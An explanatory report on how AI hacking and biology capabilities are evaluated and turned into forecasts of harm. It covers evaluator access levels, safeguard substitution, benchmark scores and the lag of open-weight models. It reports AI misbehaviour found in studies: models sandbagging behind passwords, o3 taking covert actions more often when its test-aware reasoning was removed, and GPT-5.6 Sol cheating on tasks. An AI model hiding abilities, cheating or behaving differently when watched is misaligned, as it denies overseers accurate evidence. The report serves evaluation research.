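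The guidance acknowledges that source code helps attackers and that AI may increase this advantage, but it calls the advantage "usually incremental" without giving measurements. XBOW's tests partly support that description. Without the source code, the best models of spring 2026 missed only about 10% of the flaws, although having it still helped. Closing the code can therefore slow an attacker down, but it is unlikely to stop a capable AI system.

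Cal.com has a better case for closing its code than NHS England. Outsiders can use Cal.com's service only over the internet and never receive a binary, and its rewritten code has never been public. Much of the NHS code had been public for years, so anyone could have copied it, and closure will protect new NHS code better than old code. The argument that closed code has fewer readers also depends on who owns the code. Microsoft can replace outside readers with its own specialists and MDASH, but a small company may not be able to. Outside readers can also miss flaws, such as the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg.

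The dispute is unresolved. In September, *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) said that NHS England had published no analysis of the threat and that nobody had shown that the closures took a meaningful advantage away from attackers. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) found no sign of a reversal by late November. By Näder's count, four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May, including at least 152 since the start of September.

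These closures also make selection bias harder to avoid. Future tests can sample a withdrawn repository only through old copies, which will resemble the live system less as programmers change the code. If organisations with sensitive systems are the most likely to close their code, the remaining open code will become less representative of the software that hospitals and banks depend on.

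## Which AI models outside evaluators can test, and how deeply

Accessibility also limits which AI models evaluators can test. They would want to use the strongest existing model, with its safeguards switched off, to find out how much AI could help someone attack the hospital's firewall. But most evaluators can test only the models that companies sell to the public, on the same terms as any other customer.

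### Levels of model access

A company can let evaluators see and change more or less of a model:

| Model access | What evaluators can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | Send requests and read the answers | The released model can do at least what it did in the test. A failure could mean inability, a refusal or a badly worded request. |
| Replies with the reasoning shown | Also read the working that the model writes before its answer | Often whether the model failed, refused or cheated, if the working mentions it |
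| A version without safeguards | Make dangerous requests without being blocked | What someone who got past the safeguards could do, but not how hard it is to get past them |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether a little training brings out abilities that requests alone missed, which makes a claim of inability much stronger |
| Full weights | Read and alter the numbers the model computes while producing a reply | Whether the model's internal activity contains something its text leaves out, such as signs that it has recognised a test |

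A company can mix these kinds of access, for example by providing a version of the model without safeguards but hiding its reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the first three as one level because none of them lets evaluators look inside the model.

How deeply evaluators can test a model also depends on how long they have. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, most evaluations should get at least 20 working days. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

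### The argument for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators need more than "black-box" access, which lets them see only a model's text replies. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had little more than that at the time.

The main argument for giving evaluators more than the ability to query a model is that they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so they have to guess which ones will reveal a problem and can't rule out problems they don't find. Evaluators who have the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, study what the model has learned, and use fine-tuning to look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Documents about how the company built and tested the model would also help them choose better tests.

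The usual objection to deeper access is that it could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who work with several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a model that lacks safeguards.

Casper and colleagues reply that evaluators can run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work on the company's premises. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality contracts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts who inspect nuclear facilities on site. A company's own staff may be a bigger risk, since rivals regularly try to recruit them. These replies are fairly convincing for a few vetted evaluators working on site. Remote analysis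 is less ready because nobody has yet worked out how to make it both flexible and secure.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends text-only access as the minimum for a useful audit because it carries fewer risks, works for any kind of model, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that text-only access might be enough for a minor update, while full access might suit a model with a large jump in ability.

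### The same five models with and without training

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels of access to the same models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two did badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

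A second team had to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read replies, try different requests and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train them. It classified one model correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 sample answers, and it classified two correctly.

One extra correct answer is very weak evidence, and the team could have got two right by accusing all five models of sandbagging. But training on a single correct answer fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. That result matters more for capability evaluations, because evaluators can measure what a model can do without proving that it was hiding something. Training was a poor way to identify the sandbaggers because it also improved some of the normal models. Taylor and colleagues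 warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore than a model that hides its abilities in pursuit of its own goals.

### What access evaluators have had

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. The blog AI Lab Watch later reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since then.

By 2026, METR had much more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, with the reasoning shown, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could remove their own private information from it. Until a company approved the use of that information, it could also leave the project without METR announcing its withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell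 whether another company took part and withdrew, perhaps because of bad results. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected some of its decisions.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning visible, including a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI had to approve the published account, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

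This deeper access helped METR examine the model, but the model cheated so often that METR still couldn't get a reliable result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if those attempts counted as successes.

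METR's access is also unusual. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI still lack the time and access they need to test rigorously whether models behave differently when evaluated.

### US government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, federal agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which the government can help choose. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

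Roll Call (2026) reported that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA would develop the tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the tests may build on CAISI's work. CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. But it did not publish the document, the measures used in the tests or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The document was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

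The framework could let the government see stronger models earlier than other outsiders can, but the public can't check whether the tests include closed targets such as firewalls. The 30 days also count back from a release, so the government might never see a model a company keeps for its own use.

### Stronger models that outsiders can't test

Companies usually use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic then gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's test report on Claude Opus 4.8, a later public model, describes Opus 4.8 as still "substantially behind Mythos Preview" at hacking. An evaluator who tested only Opus 4.8 would have underestimated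 the hacking ability Anthropic's models had already reached.

Anthropic now releases its strongest model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Most outsiders can therefore test Anthropic's strongest model only with safeguards that prevent them from seeing everything it can do.

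These safeguards can add to the bias towards open targets. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous version, reports that Fable 5.1 will search source code for flaws but passes work on binaries to the weaker Opus 4.8. An evaluator could test Fable 5.1 on OpenSSL's source code, but a test on the firewall's firmware might measure Opus 4.8 instead. The safeguards probably don't catch all such work, since the public Fable 5.1 produced gradable results on most of SRE-Bench's binaries.

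### Refusals that look like inability

When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable, either the model refuses or a weaker Claude model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, explains that the coding tool Claude Code recorded such switches in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't check the logs could attribute the weaker model's answers to Fable.

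The testing company Vals AI calculated some scores in two ways. In the table below, the figures for Fable 5 come from that article, and those for Fable 5.1 from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Test | Model | Weaker model's answers counted | Flagged tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
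| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Fable 5 ranks 94th on GPQA Diamond, with 55.56%, if every refusal counts as a wrong answer, and second, with 93.18%, if answers from Opus 4.8 are included. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. If nobody knows how it would have answered the flagged questions, its own score could be anywhere from 55.56% to at least 93.18%. The overall index hardly changes between the two methods, so a reader who saw only that average would miss the problem.

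On Terminal-Bench 2.1, weaker models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The difference between the score that includes their help and the score that counts all 23 tasks as failures implies that 16 of the 23 succeeded. The second score would therefore understate Fable 5.1's ability if Fable 5.1 could have done most of what the weaker models did.

Anthropic has also published a direct comparison of the two forms. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its hacking safeguards intervened, although paddo points out that none of the tasks is about hacking. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone could produce a gap this large if the two sets of runs were independent. But Anthropic's explanation is credible because it could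 see where the safeguards had intervened.

Refusals can also hide progress from one model to the next. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's hacking tests, but with safeguards the two performed about equally. An outsider who compared the public versions could have concluded that the newer model was no better at hacking.

According to paddo, the substitute model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in one of Anthropic's tests of how well coding agents resist attacks. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That is useful evidence about those 369 requests, but the filters had already removed the requests they classified as most dangerous.

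Someone assessing the hospital's risk would want scores both with and without safeguards, because an attacker might get around the safeguards or use a model that has none.

Anthropic's data retention rules can also prevent tests. Fable 5 users had to let the company keep their requests and the model's replies for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning puzzle benchmark, declined to test the model on its private questions under those terms. The evaluators most careful about contamination may therefore be the least willing to test such a model.

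### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers who study what happens inside AI models mostly use open-weight ones, because they need the weights, which the companies with the strongest models rarely share. Casper and colleagues note that most academic evaluations historically used models with openly available weights, data and methods. This creates another selection bias, since open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones and may differ from them in other ways.

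Some findings from open models also apply to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models. This suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses, although GPT-4 and Claude 2 are now very old.

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own closed models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, describes Anthropic's search for signs that Mythos Preview had recognised a test. Such signs appeared in the model's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, while unspoken ones appeared in its internal activity 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of them. But the 6.5% may include false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues' second team examined the internal activity of the Llama models,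 odd habits in the normal ones produced false signs of deception.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research deleted passages speculating about being tested from the reasoning of o3, a closed model. o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment measured o3's tendencies rather than its capabilities, but it required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

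Methods from open-weight research can be useful on strong closed models, but it's much less clear whether particular results carry over. For example, one sample answer restored the hidden abilities of two altered Llama models, but this doesn't show that it would do the same for Mythos. Taylor and colleagues list their reliance on a single base model as a limitation. Apollo Research wants companies to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access their internal testers get, which would allow outsiders to repeat such experiments on the strongest closed models.

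## How the choice of targets changes forecasts of harm

The hospital's risk manager can't tell from a test score alone how much damage to expect from AI-assisted attacks. A forecast also needs estimates of:

- how often attacks succeed against real targets
- how many attackers there are, and how many attempts each makes in a year
- how much damage a successful attack does
- how much of that damage defenders prevent by responding

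The simplest forecast multiplies these together:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success × (1 − share prevented)

Forecasters use the test score, which isn't itself in the formula, as evidence about the success rate. The bias from testing only open targets therefore enters the forecast through their estimate of that rate.

### How an error in the success rate spreads

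Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attack 40 hospitals a year and that 5% of the attacks succeed. Each successful attack does $1 million of damage, and defenders prevent a quarter of the damage. The first row of the table gives the resulting forecast, and each other row changes one number.

| Assumption | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|
| 100 groups, 5% success | $150 million |
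| 100 groups, 3% success | $90 million |
| 30 groups, 5% success | $45 million |
| 500 groups, 5% success | $750 million |

If the forecaster took the 5% success rate from tests on open software and the true rate against hospitals is 3%, both the success rate and the forecast are 67% too high, because the forecast is proportional to the success rate. But if nobody knows whether there are 30 groups of attackers or 500, the forecast could be anywhere from $45 million to $750 million, a range of nearly 17 to 1. Finding out how many groups there are would therefore improve the forecast much more than correcting the bias.

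The bias matters more when success is rare. An error of two percentage points is modest if the true rate is 3%, but if the true rate is 0.1% and the forecast uses 2.1%, the forecast is 21 times too high.

A higher success rate may also attract more groups of attackers. If the number of groups grows in proportion to the success rate, a forecaster who overestimates the rate by 67% will also overestimate the number of groups by 67%, and the forecast of harm will be about 2.8 times the correct figure.

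Forecasting an attack step by step can make the bias larger. If an attack has ten steps and the forecaster thinks each succeeds 90% of the time, the forecast for the whole attack is about 35%. If each step really succeeds 80% of the time, the true figure is about 11%. Errors in different steps are less likely to cancel out when every estimate comes from the same kind of open target, because the errors are then likely to be related.

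The choice of targets can also distort the damage estimate. Suppose that 90% of attempts are on small clinics, where 10% succeed and each success costs $100,000. The rest are on large hospitals, where 1% succeed and each success costs $10 million. The average attempt does $19,000 of damage. A forecaster who multiplied the average success rate (9.1%) by the average cost of a success across all the organisations attacked ($1.09 million) would get about $99,000. This is more than five times the correct figure because the hospitals, which have the most to lose, are also harder to break into.

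### Why a capable model may do little harm

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticises researchers who present a completed hacking task as direct evidence of risk. A benchmark gives only part of the information needed to estimate how often attackers might use an ability, because it doesn't measure whether they would want to. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people can carry out attacks.

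Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this approach on chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 questions and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now very old. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. They considered the risk only moderate because the answers sped up known techniques but did not let a complete novice carry out an attack. They expected more risk from AI that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack, since this would save labour and let criminals attack more victims. Newer models that complete long attacks on simulated networks are much closer to automating those stages.

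One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection is a good reason to run capability tests, but not to use the scores as forecasts.

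### Turning benchmark tasks into risk estimates

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate the missing parts of the forecast by asking experts. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) considered criminals who use targeted emails to get into one of the largest US companies. They asked experts how likely the criminals would then be to create and install working malware.

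Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25% without AI. The experts in the pilot saw five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They discussed their answers in small groups and revised them. They estimated 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

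If everything else stayed the same, an increase from 25% to between 40% and 65% would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6. But these numbers come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the team excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The Cybench tasks are also competition exercises, while the scenario concerns a large company's network, so the experts had to judge how far the skill would carry over. They had 15 minutes for each task.

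A larger SaferAI study followed in December. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage. The team calculated the probability of success by splitting each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' goals and methods, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

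The team considered about two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws. It chose them partly for realism and partly because the tasks have clear scores and the team could rank them by difficulty. Neither benchmark includes closed commercial products or covers tricking people, although several of the scenarios depend on tricking people. The team assumed that success on the benchmarks would still give some indication of performance on those steps.

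Nine of the 43 experts the team approached estimated ten uncertain quantities in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company through an internet-facing application. They estimated each quantity for five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed the results and answered again.

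Each estimate combines a judgement about how well an AI system's skill on open projects carries over to the victim's software with a judgement about how much that skill would help a criminal. An expert may well have made a sensible allowance for closed software, but this is hard to check from a single number. Asking for the two judgements separately would make it easier to replace the first with data once somebody has tested closed targets.

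The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This fits the invented example, in which uncertainty about attackers mattered more than the bias. Part of the difference, though, arises because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues analysed all nine scenarios and found that the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total damage.

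For the other eight scenarios, that analysis used estimates from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. Its estimates also varied less than the humans' did. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes four checks on such simulated experts, including whether their estimates move in the right direction when the attacker is more skilled or the defender better prepared. These checks can expose inconsistent answers but can't show that the estimates are accurate.

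In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The team attribute the decrease partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so removed some very costly outcomes from the average. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Some of the study's assumptions probably raise its forecasts. It assumes that attackers can use the AI system's full abilities, with no working safeguards, and it leaves out any new defences. The team expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, so leaving out new defences is reasonable for a short-term forecast. It is much less reasonable over several years, because firms like Microsoft already use AI to find and fix flaws in their own products.

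### "Hardened" systems in OpenAI's safety threshold

AI companies also use test results to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day attacks by itself "across many hardened real-world systems". A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

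In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that, based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI then concluded that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold.

The main published scores come from different targets than those in the threshold. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives the scores on ExploitBench, on a version of it rebuilt with newer flaws, and on ExploitGym. Irregular tested the model independently and published some of its scores in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated network with stronger security than "The Last Ones".

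| Test | Targets | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 100% |
| Rebuilt ExploitBench | Flaws from the previous three months | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Known flaws in open-source software | 42.4% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | Individual challenges | 100% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | Individual challenges | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | A simulated network with no planted way in | Solved in every completed run |

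ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a known flaw, whereas the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on the rebuilt version, which uses more recent flaws. Astra's training data may have included discussions of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, someone forecasting attacks that use new flaws should give more weight to the lower score.

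Zero Energy comes closest to the part of the threshold about whole attacks. AISI did not deliberately place a route through the network, so the models had to find their own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without the restrictions an ordinary customer would face. The network was still a simulation.

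Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This finding and the Critical rating can both be correct, because a system can be hardened without being as secure as the toughest targets in Irregular's tests. An up-to-date, carefully configured hospital firewall might count as hardened under one definition and not under another. A threshold would be easier to check if it specified kinds of systems and a success rate.

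In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and 52% at avoiding detection, compared with 85% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast based only on the first score would show a larger increase in danger to a well-monitored bank than the second score supports.

OpenAI's decision still seems reasonable. The rating requires stronger safeguards, and applying them a few months early does much less harm than applying them after a serious attack. A company that waited for proof from tests on many closed, hardened products would probably act too late, because those tests are slow and few outsiders can run them. But a cautious rating is a poor basis for forecasting damage because it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed.

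### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

The choice of targets also affects how much time defenders think they have. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and its maker can't withdraw it later. If open-weight models reach a given hacking ability some months after closed ones, defenders can use those months to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or finding flaws in websites. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. The second used "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was about four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the long attack.

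AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has only a few networks to test on. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it was worse at keeping a long plan going. For the hospital, the seven-month figure may still be more relevant, since real break-ins require many steps.

Other estimates use different tests and models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several public hacking benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym.

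| Source | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several public hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building complete attacks, compared with Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
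| Axios | GLM-5.3 | CyberGym score of 84.5% | None: ahead of Claude Fable 5 |

The CyberGym result is the least reliable guide to the lag because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments, and CyberGym tests a similar skill on open-source software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did worse than Western ones on other security and coding tests.

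A harder goal can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look much larger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the joint British and American tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 tasks. An attacker who needs to take over a machine would care more about that outcome than about easier parts of the tasks, where Kimi K3 could have been close behind.

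Anthropic's estimate of five months and Epoch AI's of six to seven are harder to reconcile. If Lee and Barry count back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, their estimate puts the model level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared in April. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. Six to seven months is the better estimate of the lag in overall ability, while five months is a reasonable estimate of how soon criminals could first get a freely available model with this kind of skill.

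Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that it was 93 days in early December. A security team that used a general figure would probably underestimate how long it has to prepare.

### Public tests may make the lag look shorter

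CAISI's programming results suggest that the choice between public and private tests could greatly affect how models compare. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap of about 6 points. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite tools in another programming language, they scored 78.0% and 41.7%, a gap of about 36 points.

Contamination may explain part of this, because it can make GLM-5.2 look closer to the leading models than it is. But PortBench also tests a different skill, and scores on SWE-bench Verified are already so high that the best models have little room to score much higher. CAISI did not use a private test for hacking. If the same pattern holds for hacking, CAISI's four-month estimate is too short for attacks on software the models have never seen.

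### What the lag means for a hospital

Suppose the hospital needs five months to replace its old firewall and separate its medical devices from the office network, and starts on the day a new closed model comes out. If open-weight models catch up after four months, the hospital will be exposed for one month. If they take seven months, it will finish two months early. If there is no lag, it will be exposed for the whole five months.

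The time hospitals have to prepare may be shorter than the measured lag. Hospitals may not learn what a closed model can do until weeks after its release, and most had no access to Mythos Preview. Its selected partners used their head start to look for flaws, but finding a flaw protects a hospital only after the product's maker has fixed it and the hospital has installed the update. An attacker who can get around a closed model's safeguards does not have to wait out the lag.

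In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied six Firefox releases for which developers had published the security fixes before users received the update. GLM-5.3 turned fixes in all six into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Users of open software may therefore have very little time to protect themselves once a fix is public. The result may not carry over to the hospital's firewall, because its maker doesn't publish fixes as source code.

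Open-weight models also affect the number of attempts in the forecast. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, so $8,500 would pay for about 185 runs with GLM-5.2 or 100 with Opus 4.5. Attackers could therefore do as much damage with a model that is several months behind as with a better one if they use it nearly twice as often.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight progress had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. That was premature. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Restricting access gave defenders some time, but by the end of September Anthropic itself wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived.

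The time available could also change with each new model. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and warned that its July result didn't show how quickly open-weight models would match closed models' big improvement that April. Planning for about four months is sensible for urgent work such as installing updates. A seven-month plan for less exposed systems would be safer only if the hospital could speed it up at short notice.

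### Biology: test questions, forecasts and a laboratory trial

Forecasts of biological harm have a similar problem. A written test can measure an AI system's knowledge, but the forecast depends on whether people can do difficult hands-on work with the system's help.

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* from 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, some with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

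The Forecasting Research Institute used this test in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if an AI system matched a team of top virologists on the test. Most experts didn't expect an AI system to do this before 2030, but later testing showed that o3 already had.

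The experts' median estimate fell to 0.4% when they assumed compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on closed AI models. In these forecasts, the defences cancel most of the increase, so misjudging how well they would work could matter as much as misjudging what the test score means.

A randomised trial has since measured part of what the experts had to guess. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks in place of more dangerous work. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group.

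An AI system that outscored virologists on written questions did not make novices much more successful in the laboratory. The laboratory trial is better evidence than the written test of what beginners can do with AI help, but with only about nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a real effect. An analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models used in the trial were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

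The trial doesn't refute the 1.5% forecast either. One unusually skilled and determined group could cause a large epidemic, and the average novice's performance is weak evidence of what such a group could do. To connect the trial to the forecast, forecasters would need to know how much AI helps people who already have some training and how many of them would want to cause harm.

### Checking forecasts against recorded attacks

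The most direct way to check a forecast of harm is to count the attacks that follow, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda did for phishing. The FBI's complaint centre did not receive notably more phishing reports in 2023 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models could write convincing emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit that tracks such attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The numbers then stayed fairly stable.

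If the closure caused the drop, the supply of web addresses probably limited phishing more than the effort of writing emails did. The studies may also have tested the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers deliberately make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a model's ability to write a perfect email would be of little use to them. Criminals may also have adopted AI slowly, and these figures cover only about the first two years.

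Counts like these can miss changes in harm. If AI made phishing emails more convincing, people would lose more money even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Victims might also report fewer attacks because they noticed fewer. If the real number of attacks doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while the share detected fell from 40% to 20%, the recorded number would stay at 400.

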